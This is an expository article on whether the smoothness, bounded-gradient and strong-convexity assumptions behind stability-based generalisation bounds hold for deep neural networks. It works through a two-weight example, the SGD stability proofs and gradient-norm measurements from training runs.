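# Do the smoothness and strong-convexity assumptions of generalisation theory hold for deep neural networks, and what breaks when they fail?

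## What do the standard assumptions say?

Generalisation theory studies how well a trained model performs on data outside its training set. Many of its theorems guarantee that a model's error on new data will be close to its error on the training data if the function that training minimises has a certain shape. For some simple models, the function has most of that shape. This is much less clear for deep neural networks, but researchers often apply the same theorems to them. For example, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, offered their theorems as part of the reason why large networks do well on new data.

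A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Write $w$ for the full list of them. For any setting of $w$ the network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. A loss $f(w; z)$ scores the output on one example $z$, with higher scores for worse answers. The training objective, or empirical risk, is the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

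$$F(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(w; z_i).$$

Training searches for weights that make the training objective $F$ small. The model is useful if its expected loss on a fresh example from the same source is also small. The generalisation gap is this expected loss minus $F$.

We can picture $F$ as a landscape, where each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. The gradient $\nabla F(w)$ is the list of slopes at $w$, one for each weight. It points in the steepest uphill direction, and its length is the steepness. Gradient descent starts at some $w$ and repeatedly steps downhill, replacing $w$ by $w - \eta \nabla F(w)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses the gradient for one randomly chosen example, or a small batch, which takes far less computation than averaging over the whole training set at every step.

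The Hessian $\nabla^2 F(w)$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$ at $w$. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the landscape along the corresponding eigenvector, positive where the landscape curves upward, as in a valley, and negative where it curves downward, as on a ridge. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and a direction with zero or nearly zero curvature is called flat.

### The four assumptions

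Bounded gradients, which most papers call an $L$-Lipschitz loss, means that the loss on any example is never steeper than a constant $L$:

$$\|\nabla f(w; z)\| \le L.$$

If the loss is Lipschitz in the weights with constant $L$, then two sets of weights a distance $d$ apart have losses that differ by at most $Ld$ on any example. This lets us bound a difference in loss by bounding the difference in weights.

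Smoothness with constant $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient changes from one set of weights $u$ to another set $v$:

$$\|\nabla f(u; z) - \nabla f(v; z)\| \le \beta \|u - v\|.$$

If a loss function is $\beta$-smooth, every eigenvalue of its Hessian lies between $-\beta$ and $\beta$ wherever the Hessian exists. The word "smooth" is a little misleading, since a function can have derivatives of every order and still fail this condition. Proofs use smoothness to limit how fast two training runs separate. Hardt and colleagues show that when both runs take a gradient step of size $\eta$ on the same example, the distance between their parameters grows by a factor of at most $1 + \eta\beta$.

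Strong convexity with constant $\gamma > 0$ says that the loss curves upward at least as much as a bowl of curvature $\gamma$:

$$f(u; z) \ge f(v; z) + \langle \nabla f(v; z),\, u - v\rangle + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|u - v\|^2.$$

If the loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex, every eigenvalue of its Hessian is at least $\gamma$, and it has only one minimum. Proofs use strong convexity to show that two runs move closer together. With a step size $\eta$ of at most $1/\beta$, each step the runs share multiplies the distance between them by at most $1 - \eta\gamma$, which is less than one. Over a hundred steps, a factor of 1.5 per step allows the distance to grow about $4 \times 10^{17}$ times, while a factor of 0.95 cuts it to 0.6 per cent of its starting value.

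A Lipschitz Hessian with constant $\rho$ means that the curvature itself changes slowly:

$$\|\nabla^2 f(u; z) - \nabla^2 f(v; z)\| \le \rho \|u - v\|.$$

This means that if a proof replaces the loss around a point with the quadratic function that has the same value, slope and curvature there, the error at distance $d$ from the point is at most $\rho d^3/6$.

Recent papers still make these assumptions. *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models* (Wang and Choromanska, 2025) lists bounded gradients and smoothness as conditions for every entry in its table of generalisation bounds for SGD and related methods. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (Regehr, Kamath and Lowy, 2026) adds strong convexity to study machine unlearning, the removal of chosen examples' influence from a trained model. One of the earlier unlearning methods it compares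 takes a single corrective step computed from the Hessian, and also needs the Hessian to be Lipschitz.

### A network with two weights

A network small enough to work out by hand already fails all four. It takes a number $x$, multiplies it by a weight $a$, then multiplies the result by a weight $b$. Train it on one example, with input 1 and correct output 1, and let the loss be half the squared error:

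$$f(a, b) = \frac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2.$$

Theorists use this loss and its close variants as a test case. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, value it because it shares several difficulties with real networks, including non-convexity and an unlimited set of minima.

The derivatives are short. The error $ab - 1$ changes at rate $b$ as $a$ moves and at rate $a$ as $b$ moves, so the chain rule gives

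$$\nabla f = (ab - 1)\,(b,\ a), \qquad \nabla^2 f = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 2ab - 1 \\ 2ab - 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradient vanishes at the origin, a saddle point where the loss is 1/2, and on the curve $ab = 1$, where the loss is zero. On this curve the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian equal 1, so its determinant is $a^2b^2 - 1 = 0$. Its trace is $a^2 + b^2$, so its eigenvalues are $0$ and $a^2 + b^2$. The zero eigenvalue is the curvature along the curve, where raising one weight and lowering the other leaves the product, and so the loss, unchanged. The other eigenvalue, the sharpness, is the curvature across the curve.

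Now take the assumptions over the whole plane.

The bounded-gradient assumption fails because the gradient at $a = b = t$ has length $\sqrt{2}\,t\,|t^2 - 1|$, which grows without limit as $t$ increases. At $t = 10$ it is about 1,400.

Smoothness fails even among perfect solutions. The points $(10, 0.1)$ and $(100, 0.01)$ are both minima, and their networks compute exactly the same function, but the sharpness is 100.01 at the first and about 10,000 at the second.

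The Hessian is not Lipschitz either. Moving from $(0, b)$ to $(0, b + 1)$ covers a distance of 1 but changes the Hessian's top-left entry by $2b + 1$, which grows without bound as $b$ increases.

The loss is not strongly convex, because it is not even convex. If it were convex, the loss at the midpoint between two points would never be more than the average of the losses at those points. But $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both have loss 0, while their midpoint, the origin, has loss 1/2. This failure comes from a symmetry, as flipping the sign of both weights doesn't change the network's output. Larger networks have similar symmetries, such as swapping two hidden units, so the failure is not specific to this small example.

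### Why strong convexity and bounded gradients conflict

Quite apart from neural networks, no function can satisfy both strong convexity and bounded gradients on all of weight space. Write the strong-convexity inequality once as above and once with $u$ and $v$ exchanged, and add the two. The result is

$$\langle \nabla f(u) - \nabla f(v),\, u - v \rangle \ge \gamma \|u - v\|^2,$$

so the two gradients differ by at least $\gamma\|u - v\|$. If neither gradient is longer than $L$, they differ by at most $2L$. Hence $\|u - v\| \le 2L/\gamma$ for every pair of points, which is absurd in a space without edges. The plain parabola $\gamma w^2/2$ shows the same thing at a glance: its slope is $\gamma w$, and it gets steeper for ever.

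Strong convexity and bounded gradients cannot both hold on an unbounded domain. This is elementary, but a fair number of people have missed it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *SGD and Hogwild! Convergence Without the Bounded Gradients Assumption* that the classical analysis of SGD for strongly convex problems assumed both. *Unified Analysis of Decentralized Gradient Descent* (2025) calls this pairing a common misconception and lists eight references that contain it.

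Carefully stated theorems avoid the conflict between strong convexity and a bounded gradient by restricting the weights to a ball. Hardt and colleagues use projected SGD, which moves the weights back to the nearest point in the ball whenever a step carries them outside it. They choose the ball using a penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2$ on large weights, a common addition to the training objective. Suppose the loss is nonnegative and averages 1 at $w = 0$. The weights $w^*$ that minimise the penalised loss can do no worse than $w = 0$, so $\frac{\mu}{2}\|w^*\|^2 \le 1$ and $w^*$ lies within $\sqrt{2/\mu}$ of the origin. For $\mu = 0.01$, that radius is about 14. A smooth loss has a bounded gradient inside such a ball, so the conflict disappears. Regehr and colleagues also restrict the weights to a region of finite width.

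Restricting the weights to a ball removes the conflict between the two assumptions, but it does not make a non-convex loss convex. On the disc of radius 2 around the origin, the two-weight loss has gradients no longer than 6, curvature no larger than 7 and a Lipschitz-Hessian constant of 6. Three of the four assumptions therefore hold there with modest constants, but strong convexity fails because the disc contains the minima $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ and the saddle between them.

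The penalty does not help either, because making it strong enough for strong convexity on a disc around the origin also prevents this network from learning. At the origin the unpenalised Hessian has an eigenvalue of $-1$, so strong convexity on any such disc requires $\mu > 1$. But $a^2 + b^2 \ge 2|ab|$, so the penalised loss is at least $\frac{1}{2}(p - 1)^2 + \mu|p|$ with $p = ab$, and for $\mu \ge 1$ this bound is smallest at $p = 0$. The only minimum is then $a = b = 0$, where the network outputs zero for every input.

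### Everywhere, along the path, or near the final weights

An assumption may have to hold everywhere in weight space, along the path that training takes, or only near the final weights. These are very different requirements, and papers do not always make clear which one their results need.

Calculation shows that ordinary networks do not satisfy the smoothness assumption globally. Patel, Zhang and Tian (2021), in *Global Convergence and Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that even a simple feed-forward classifier has no global smoothness constant. *The Challenges of Optimization For Data Science* (2024) shows the same for a four-layer network with one unit per layer, and that its Hessian is not globally Lipschitz either.

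Smoothness does hold with some constant on a bounded region, provided the network's activation functions (the nonlinear functions between its layers) and its loss are twice continuously differentiable, but the constant may be too large to be useful. *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* (Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues, 2023) studies the two-weight loss extended to a product of any number of weights. With ten weights, all equal to 2, the curvature along any single weight is $2^{18}$, or 262,144, at a point only 6.3 from the origin.

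With the ReLU activation, which outputs $\max(0, s)$ for an input $s$, even restricting the weights to a bounded region may not make the loss smooth. Katende (2025), in *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning*, analyses a single ReLU unit with weights $w$ and $b$, input $x$ and a nonzero target $y$. Where $wx + b$ is negative, the unit's output and the gradient of the squared-error loss are both zero. Just across the boundary, the gradient is close to $-y(x, 1)$. Two points on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close while their gradients still differ by a fixed amount, so no finite $\beta$ works on any region that the boundary crosses. Katende adds that smoothness can still hold within a region where the unit stays on or stays off, so a training run can be well behaved even though smoothness fails globally.

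The path version depends on the run. If the two-weight network starts at $(2, 0)$ with step size 0.1, the weights move to $(2, 0.2)$, then to $(2.01, 0.32)$, and settle near $(2.04, 0.49)$. On this run the gradient is never longer than 2 and the sharpness stays below 4.5, although neither is bounded over the whole plane. If the network starts at $(10, 0)$ with the same step size, the weights reach about $(-50, 59)$ after three steps, and later steps take them even farther out. Constants measured on one run are therefore of little use for predicting a run that starts elsewhere.

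The step size also limits where a run can end, which provides some of the control over curvature that the smoothness assumption was supposed to provide. Near a minimum, one step multiplies a small displacement across the valley by $1 - \eta(a^2 + b^2)$. Moon (2026) notes in *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* that the displacement grows unless the sharpness $a^2 + b^2$ is at most $2/\eta$. Gradient descent with step size 0.1 therefore cannot normally come to rest at a minimum with sharpness above 20, whatever the rest of the landscape looks like.

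For larger networks, one has to measure smoothness. *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky, 2024) divides the size of the change in the gradient between consecutive steps by the distance the weights moved. If the loss is smooth with constant $\beta$, this ratio can never exceed $\beta$. A ratio above a proposed $\beta$ therefore rules it out, but a lower ratio doesn't prove that it holds, because the measurement covers only the points the run visited. Proofs that compare two runs need the constant to hold at both runs' weights and on the straight line between them, and measurements on one run don't cover all of those points.

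Strong convexity near the final weights matters most to methods that approximate the loss by a quadratic around a trained model. This local version also fails in the two-weight network. The Hessian has a zero eigenvalue at every minimum, and its determinant, $(1 - ab)(3ab - 1)$, turns negative as soon as $ab$ passes 1, so every disc around a minimum, however small, contains points where the loss curves downward in some direction. At $(1.1, 1.1)$, for instance, the eigenvalues are 2.63 and $-0.21$.

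Networks with millions of weights could in principle behave better than this near the weights where training stops, or worse earlier in training. Whether the four assumptions hold everywhere is settled, but it is still an open empirical question how closely they hold along the training path and near the final weights, and with what constants.

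## How do the assumptions produce a bound on the generalisation gap?

The effect of a failed assumption depends on its role in the proof. The best-known proofs for SGD bound the generalisation gap by bounding how much the trained model changes when a single training example changes.

Suppose an engineer trains a classifier on 50,000 photographs, then replaces one photograph and trains again from scratch. If the two classifiers have nearly the same loss on every possible photograph, no single example had much effect on training. A classifier that memorised its training photographs would fail this test, because its loss on the replaced photograph would be low only when that photograph was in the training set.

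### From stability to the generalisation gap

Two training sets are neighbouring datasets if they differ in one example. Write $A(S)$ for the weights that training produces from a dataset $S$. Training is uniformly stable with constant $\varepsilon$ if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets $S$ and $S'$ and every example $z$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[f(A(S); z) - f(A(S'); z)] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the expectation is over the randomness of training, such as the order in which SGD draws examples. The idea comes from Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*. Their version removes an example instead of replacing it, which makes a difference of at most a factor of two. Hardt and colleagues use the version above.

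Uniform stability bounds the expected generalisation gap, and the proof is short. Let $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ be a training set and $z'$ a fresh example from the same distribution. Let $S^{i}$ be $S$ with $z_i$ replaced by $z'$.

Since $z'$ played no part in training on $S$, the expected loss on new data is $\mathbb{E} f(A(S); z')$. The expected loss on the $i$-th training example is $\mathbb{E} f(A(S); z_i)$. But $z_i$ and $z'$ are independent draws from the same source, so exchanging their names changes no expectation. The exchange turns $S$ into $S^i$ and $z_i$ into $z'$, so the expected loss on the $i$-th training example also equals $\mathbb{E} f(A(S^i); z')$. Averaging over $i$ and subtracting gives

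$$\mathbb{E}[\text{generalisation gap}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\,[f(A(S); z') - f(A(S^i); z')].$$

Each term compares two models on the same example $z'$, one trained without it and one trained with it. $S$ and $S^i$ are neighbouring datasets, so every term is at most $\varepsilon$, and so is the average.

This argument does not depend on the shape of the loss. The last formula is an equality, so the expected gap is exactly an average sensitivity to single examples. The bound becomes loose only when we replace this average with the worst case over all datasets and examples.

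The bounds require a graded loss, such as the squared error. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that if the loss only counts mistakes, scoring 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, a deterministic algorithm's uniform stability is either 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the algorithm returns the same classifier whatever the data.

The swap argument also covers only the average over training sets, whereas an engineer has just one. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove a version for a single training set. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and removing an example changes it by at most $s$, then with probability 95 per cent the gap is at most

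$$2s + (4ns + 1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

With $n = 50{,}000$, this multiplies $s$ by about 1,100, so the bound is vacuous (no smaller than the largest possible loss) unless $s$ is below about 0.0009. Feldman and Vondrak improved on this in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, showing that the mean squared gap is at most a constant times $s^2 + 1/n$. A typical gap is therefore of the order of $s$ plus $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.0045 here.

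### Minimisers of a penalised loss

The shape of the loss matters when we try to show that training is stable. If the gradients are bounded by $L$, we can work with the distance between the trained weights instead of the difference in loss. Shin and Park (2026), in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, show that the generalisation gap is at most the uniform stability, which is at most $L$ times the worst-case expected distance between the two sets of trained weights. We then need to bound that distance.

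Bousquet and Elisseeff bounded how much removing one training example can change the loss, for algorithms that return the exact minimiser of a convex loss plus a penalty on the model's norm. For a linear model with penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$, inputs of length at most $\kappa$, and a loss that changes by at most $\sigma$ per unit change in the prediction, removing one of the $n$ training examples changes the loss on any example by at most $\sigma^2\kappa^2/(2\lambda n)$. The same formula covers kernel methods such as support vector machines.

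For differentiable losses there is a short way to see where the terms come from. Write the penalty as $\frac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2$, which adds $\mu$ to every curvature, so that the penalised objective is strongly convex with constant $\mu$. Let $u$ be its minimiser for $S$ and $v$ its minimiser for the neighbouring dataset $S'$. The gradient of the objective for $S$ is zero at $u$. At $v$ the gradient of the objective for $S'$ is zero, and the two objectives differ in one example out of $n$, so the gradient of the objective for $S$ at $v$ has length at most $2L/n$. The previous section showed that the gradients of a strongly convex function at two points differ by at least $\mu$ times the distance between them. Hence

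$$\|u - v\| \le \frac{2L}{\mu n}, \qquad \varepsilon \le \frac{2L^2}{\mu n}.$$

This bound is Bousquet and Elisseeff's formula with $\lambda = \mu/2$ and $L = \sigma\kappa$, doubled because we replaced an example instead of removing it. With $n = 50{,}000$, $L = 1$ and $\mu = 0.01$, the bound is 0.004.

Replacing one training example changes the slope of the training loss by at most $2L/n$. This barely moves the minimum if the loss is strongly curved, but it can move the minimum a long way along a flat direction, and then the argument gives no bound. Bousquet and Elisseeff accordingly warn that to be stable in their sense, an algorithm must depart significantly from plain minimisation of the training loss and accept some training errors as a result.

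### Two runs of SGD

The argument for minimisers also requires the algorithm to reach the minimum, but SGD on a neural network stops somewhere along its path. Hardt and colleagues therefore compared whole paths. They consider running SGD on two neighbouring datasets $S$ and $S'$, with the same initial weights and the same random choice of position in the dataset at every step. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the two sets of weights after $t$ steps, so $d_0 = 0$.

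At each step, with probability $1 - 1/n$, SGD draws a position where the datasets agree, and both runs take a gradient step on the same example. The distance between the runs can still change, because their gradients may differ at different weights. The expansion factor is the most by which such a step can multiply the distance. With probability $1/n$, SGD draws the position where the datasets differ. Each run then moves by at most $\eta L$, so the step adds at most $2\eta L$ to the distance.

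The expansion factor depends on curvature. If the loss on an example is twice differentiable, its gradients at weights $u$ and $v$ differ by $H(u - v)$, where $H$ is the average of that example's Hessian along the straight line from $v$ to $u$. One step with step size $\eta$ turns the difference $u - v$ into

$$(I - \eta H)(u - v),$$

so the distance grows by a factor of at most the largest value of $|1 - \eta\lambda|$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $H$.

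If the loss is smooth and nothing more, the eigenvalues lie between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, and the factor is at most $1 + \eta\beta$. The worst case is a ridge with curvature $-\beta$, where two runs on opposite sides roll away from each other. If the loss is also convex, the eigenvalues lie between 0 and $\beta$, and the factor is at most 1 provided that $\eta \le 2/\beta$. With a larger step, the runs can overshoot the bottom of the valley and land farther apart than they began. If the loss is strongly convex, the eigenvalues are at least $\gamma$, and for $\eta \le 1/\beta$ the factor is at most $1 - \eta\gamma$. Hardt and colleagues prove these facts without second derivatives. For the convex case they use the inequality

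$$\langle \nabla f(u) - \nabla f(v),\, u - v\rangle \ge \frac{1}{\beta}\|\nabla f(u) - \nabla f(v)\|^2,$$

which holds for every smooth convex function.

### The bounds for convex and strongly convex losses

For a smooth convex loss, shared steps never increase the distance. The expected distance grows only through the differing example, by at most $2\eta_t L/n$ at step $t$. Adding these up over $T$ steps and multiplying by $L$ gives

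$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t.$$

Longer training and larger steps both weaken the guarantee, hence the "train faster, generalize better" of the paper's title.

For a strongly convex loss, the shared steps also pull the runs back together. The expected distance satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,d_{t+1} \le (1 - \eta\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\,d_t + \frac{2\eta L}{n}.$$

The pull is proportional to the distance and the push is not, so the two balance at a distance of $2L/(\gamma n)$, and the expected distance never exceeds this value. Multiplying by $L$ gives

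$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2L^2}{\gamma n},$$

however long training lasts. This is the same expression as for the penalised minimiser, with $\gamma$ in place of $\mu$. The theorem requires a constant step size of at most $1/\beta$ and weights confined to a bounded region, for the reason given in the previous section.

Neither bound can be improved much without extra assumptions about the data or the loss. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, constructed smooth losses on which the stability of SGD matches each bound up to a constant factor.

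The convex argument also relies on exact arithmetic. Shin and Park analyse full-batch gradient descent that rounds every update to a fixed grid. In their example the loss is linear, and two neighbouring datasets have average gradients that differ by an amount of order $1/n$. If a rounding threshold falls between the two updates, one run moves a full grid step farther than the other at every iteration, so uniform stability grows in proportion to $T$ and doesn't improve with more data. Uniform stability is a worst case over datasets, though, and when each example can take only two values, the expected generalisation gap is still at most $2\eta L^2 T/\sqrt{n}$, which shrinks as $n$ grows.

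### The burn-in argument for non-convex losses

Without convexity, each shared step may multiply the distance by $1 + \eta_t\beta$. Over a run, the product of these factors can approach $\exp(\beta\sum_t \eta_t)$, which grows exponentially with the number of steps if the step size is constant. Some smooth losses do produce exponential growth. Zhang and colleagues construct a quadratic that curves downward in one direction, on which the stability of SGD with a constant step size is at least $\exp(aT/2)/n^2$ for some constant $a > 0$. Hardt and colleagues found in experiments that pairs of real networks can separate much more slowly, but smoothness alone doesn't guarantee this.

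Hardt and colleagues avoid this by assuming step sizes of at most $c/t$ at step $t$. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) explains this choice. The product of factors stays polynomial in $T$ only if the step sizes add up to at most a multiple of $\log T$. Steps of $c/t$ add up to about $c\ln T$, so a separation that opens at step $t$ grows by at most a factor of $(T/t)^{\beta c}$ before the end of training.

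This still leaves the early steps, which are the largest and whose effects have the longest time to grow. With $\beta = 100$, $c = 0.1$ and $T = 500{,}000$, a separation at the first step could grow by a factor of about $10^{57}$. But SGD is unlikely to draw the one differing example so early, and the runs stay identical until it does. Hardt and colleagues call this period the burn-in.

Choose any step $t_0$. The probability that SGD draws the differing example within the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/n$. If it does, we give up on that run and charge it the maximum loss difference, which is 1 for a loss in $[0, 1]$. Otherwise the distance is still zero at step $t_0$. At each later step $t$, SGD draws the differing example with probability $1/n$. This adds at most $2cL/t$ to the distance, which later steps multiply by at most $(T/t)^{\beta c}$. Summing over $t$ and multiplying by $L$ gives

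$$\varepsilon \le \frac{t_0}{n} + \frac{2L^2}{\beta n}\left(\frac{T}{t_0}\right)^{\beta c}.$$

A longer burn-in raises the first term and lowers the second. The best choice is

$$t_0 = \left(2cL^2 \cdot T^{\beta c}\right)^{1/(\beta c + 1)}.$$

With this $t_0$, the two terms combine into the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, whose slightly different bookkeeping leaves $n - 1$ in the denominator:

$$\varepsilon \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta c}\right)\frac{t_0}{n - 1}.$$

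The bound hardly depends on training time when $\beta c$ is small, but as $\beta c$ grows it approaches $T/n$, the number of passes over the data, and so becomes vacuous after one pass.

Full-batch gradient descent has no burn-in because it uses every example at every step. Hardt and colleagues could not prove a reasonable stability bound for it on non-convex losses.

### The bounds in numbers

Suppose SGD trains on $n = 50{,}000$ examples, the size of the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small labelled images. It runs for $T = 500{,}000$ steps, or ten passes, with step size $0.1/t$ at step $t$. The loss lies in $[0, 1]$, and $L = 1$.

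The step sizes add up to $0.1 \times (\ln 500{,}000 + 0.577) \approx 1.37$. If the loss is convex, the bound is $1.37 \times 2/50{,}000 \approx 0.000055$. The bound requires $\beta \le 20$, since the first step has size 0.1 and may not exceed $2/\beta$.

If the loss is not convex, everything depends on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Best burn-in $t_0$ (steps) | Bound on the generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
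| 1 | under 1 | 0.00017 |
| 10 | about 320 | 0.013 |
| 20 | about 3,700 | 0.11 |
| 50 | about 43,000 | 1.03 |
| 100 | about 131,000 | 2.9 |

At $\beta = 1$ the non-convex bound is only about three times the convex one, and no burn-in is needed. The bound crosses 1 at a $\beta$ of about 49. Beyond that it is vacuous, because a loss in $[0, 1]$ cannot have a gap larger than 1. At $\beta = 100$ the bound is 2.9, and the best burn-in is more than two and a half passes over the data, by which time SGD has almost certainly drawn the differing example.

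The values in the table are also small largely because of the step sizes. The gradients have norm at most 1 and the step sizes sum to 1.37, so the weights can move at most 1.37 from their starting point in half a million steps. A constant step size of 0.1 would allow a total movement of 50,000, making the convex bound 2, which is also vacuous. The strongly convex bound would remain non-vacuous, at 0.004 if $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\beta \le 10$.

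Shrinking the steps further can always make the non-convex bound small. With $\beta = 100$ and $c = 0.001$ it falls to about 0.000003, but the weights can then move by only 0.014 in total. A network whose weights have hardly moved has a small generalisation gap because its loss is about equally high on training data and new data.

Ma and colleagues say that steps of order $1/t$ are rarely used in practice because training is so slow. When they trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, steps proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$ gave faster training and better accuracy than steps proportional to $1/t$. Even so, every non-convex bound in Wang and Choromanska's table assumes steps of order $1/t$, including those for SGD with momentum and for methods that seek flat regions. Later proofs relax some of the other conditions. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization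 under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) lists several for convex losses that don't assume smoothness or uniformly bounded gradients.

### Every example, not only the average

An expansion factor describes one step on one example. The SGD proofs therefore assume that the loss on each individual example has bounded gradients, is smooth and, where needed, is convex or strongly convex. These assumptions must hold even for examples outside the training set, because uniform stability covers every possible neighbouring dataset.

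Strong convexity of the average loss is much easier to achieve than strong convexity of each example's loss. Zhang and colleagues point this out for linear regression, where the loss on one example is $\frac{1}{2}(w \cdot x - y)^2$. Its Hessian is $xx^\top$, so it has zero curvature in every direction perpendicular to $x$. With the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, neither example's loss is strongly convex, although their average has curvature 1/2 in every direction. The strongly convex theorem for SGD does not apply here because it requires each example's loss to be strongly convex, whereas the argument for exact minimisers requires this only of the average. Adding a penalty to each example's loss can make it strongly convex, but Zhang and colleagues note that a penalty large enough to give a good bound also pulls the model away from a low training loss.

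A single unusual example can determine the smoothness constant $\beta$. Suppose that 49,999 inputs in a linear regression have length 1 and one has length 10. The loss on the long input has curvature 100, so the convex theorem allows steps of at most $2/100 = 0.02$. The sharpness of the training objective is at most $(49{,}999 + 100)/50{,}000 \approx 1.002$, which would allow full-batch gradient descent to take steps of almost 2. Sharpness, which experimenters usually report, can therefore be far below the $\beta$ used in the SGD proofs.

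## Are the gradients of a deep network's loss bounded?

No finite limit $L$ on gradient length holds for every setting of the weights in an ordinary deep network. Gradients usually stay finite during training, but they can be hundreds of times longer than the $L = 1$ in the previous section's worked example. The convex and strongly convex stability bounds grow with the square of $L$, so a tenfold larger $L$ makes them a hundred times larger.

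### Why the gradient grows with the weights

Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to one layer's weights is the product of that layer's input and the derivative of the loss with respect to its output. Larger weights in the layers below tend to increase the input, and larger weights in the layers above tend to increase the derivative, so both tend to increase the gradient.

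For some networks the rate of growth is exact. Ma and colleagues call a network $\Phi$ $H$-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by any $c > 0$ multiplies its output by $c^H$:

$$\Phi(cw; x) = c^H\, \Phi(w; x).$$

A ReLU network with $H$ layers and no added constants has this property, because scaling a ReLU's input by $c$ scales its output by $c$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $w$ gives

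$$\nabla \Phi(cw; x) = c^{H-1}\, \nabla \Phi(w; x).$$

Doubling every weight in a ten-layer network multiplies the gradient of its output by $2^9 = 512$. With the squared error, multiplying the weights of an $H$-layer network by $c$ makes the gradient of the loss grow faster, as $c^{2H-1}$, because the error also grows, as $c^H$. This matches the two-weight network, where $H = 2$ and the gradient grew as the cube of the weights.

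Many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signal so that the length of certain weight vectors has no effect on the output. For such a vector $w$, $H = 0$, so multiplying $w$ by $c$ multiplies the gradient by $1/c$. The gradient therefore no longer grows with the weights, but it grows without limit as they approach zero.

### Sensitivity to the weights and to the input

Researchers who study robustness use "Lipschitz constant" for a different quantity: how much a network's output can change when its input changes and its weights stay fixed. One can bound it by multiplying together the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) analyses training methods that use such input-output measures to set the size of each layer's step.

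The stability theorems require a limit on sensitivity to the weights, which a limit on sensitivity to the input doesn't provide. The two-weight network outputs $abx$, so its sensitivity to the input is $|ab|$, while its sensitivity to the weights at $x = 1$ is $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. The network computes the same function at $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and $(100, 0.01)$, with an input sensitivity of 1, but its sensitivity to the weights is about 1.4 at $(1, 1)$ and about 100 at $(100, 0.01)$.

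### Gradient norms during training

Training logs usually record the length, or norm, of the gradient averaged over a batch. In *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), which compares 32 training runs of tiny bilingual language models, the largest norm was 384.6. After the warm-up phase, only about one in 2,800 updates (4,089 of about 11.6 million) had a norm more than five times the median for the preceding hundred updates.

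A batch gradient is an average, so at least one of the 8,192 prediction targets in that batch had a gradient with norm at least 384.6. Replacing $L = 1$ with this value in the earlier CIFAR-10 example would raise the convex bound from 0.000055 to about 8, which is vacuous.

Much larger norms occur when training is unstable. In the training curves in *GFlowRL* (2026), the gradient norm of FlowRL, a reinforcement-learning method for language models, exceeded a million on 55 of 421 steps. Two other methods in the same comparison had fairly smooth norms, and the paper attributes the spikes to a normalising term that FlowRL learns during training, so this extreme case isn't typical of language models.

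Gradients don't always shrink as training converges, either. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) trained a 120-million-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens (word fragments) and saw the gradient norm more than double towards the end. A 10-billion-token run was too short to show the effect.

Gradient length is also very uneven across the network. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each token, dominates the total gradient norm. *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design* (2025) traces much of the unevenness within that layer to very frequent tokens, whose gradients are far longer than those of other tokens.

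Batch gradient norms understate the per-example norms that the theorems need to be bounded, because averaging cancels much of the variation between examples. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang et al., 2026) measured this variation in 433 training runs of image classifiers, language models and image generators. It reports the gradient noise scale $N$, the total variance of the per-example gradients divided by the squared norm of the average gradient. The mean squared norm of a single example's gradient is therefore $1 + N$ times the squared norm of the average gradient.

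For image classifiers, $N$ reached tens of thousands of images. At $N = 10{,}000$, a typical (root-mean-square) example's gradient is 100 times longer than the average gradient. For language models, $N$ reached about a million tokens. If each training sequence has 1,000 tokens, this is 1,000 sequences, and a typical sequence's gradient is about 32 times longer than the average gradient. $L$ must bound the longest gradient of any example, which can be longer than these typical ones.

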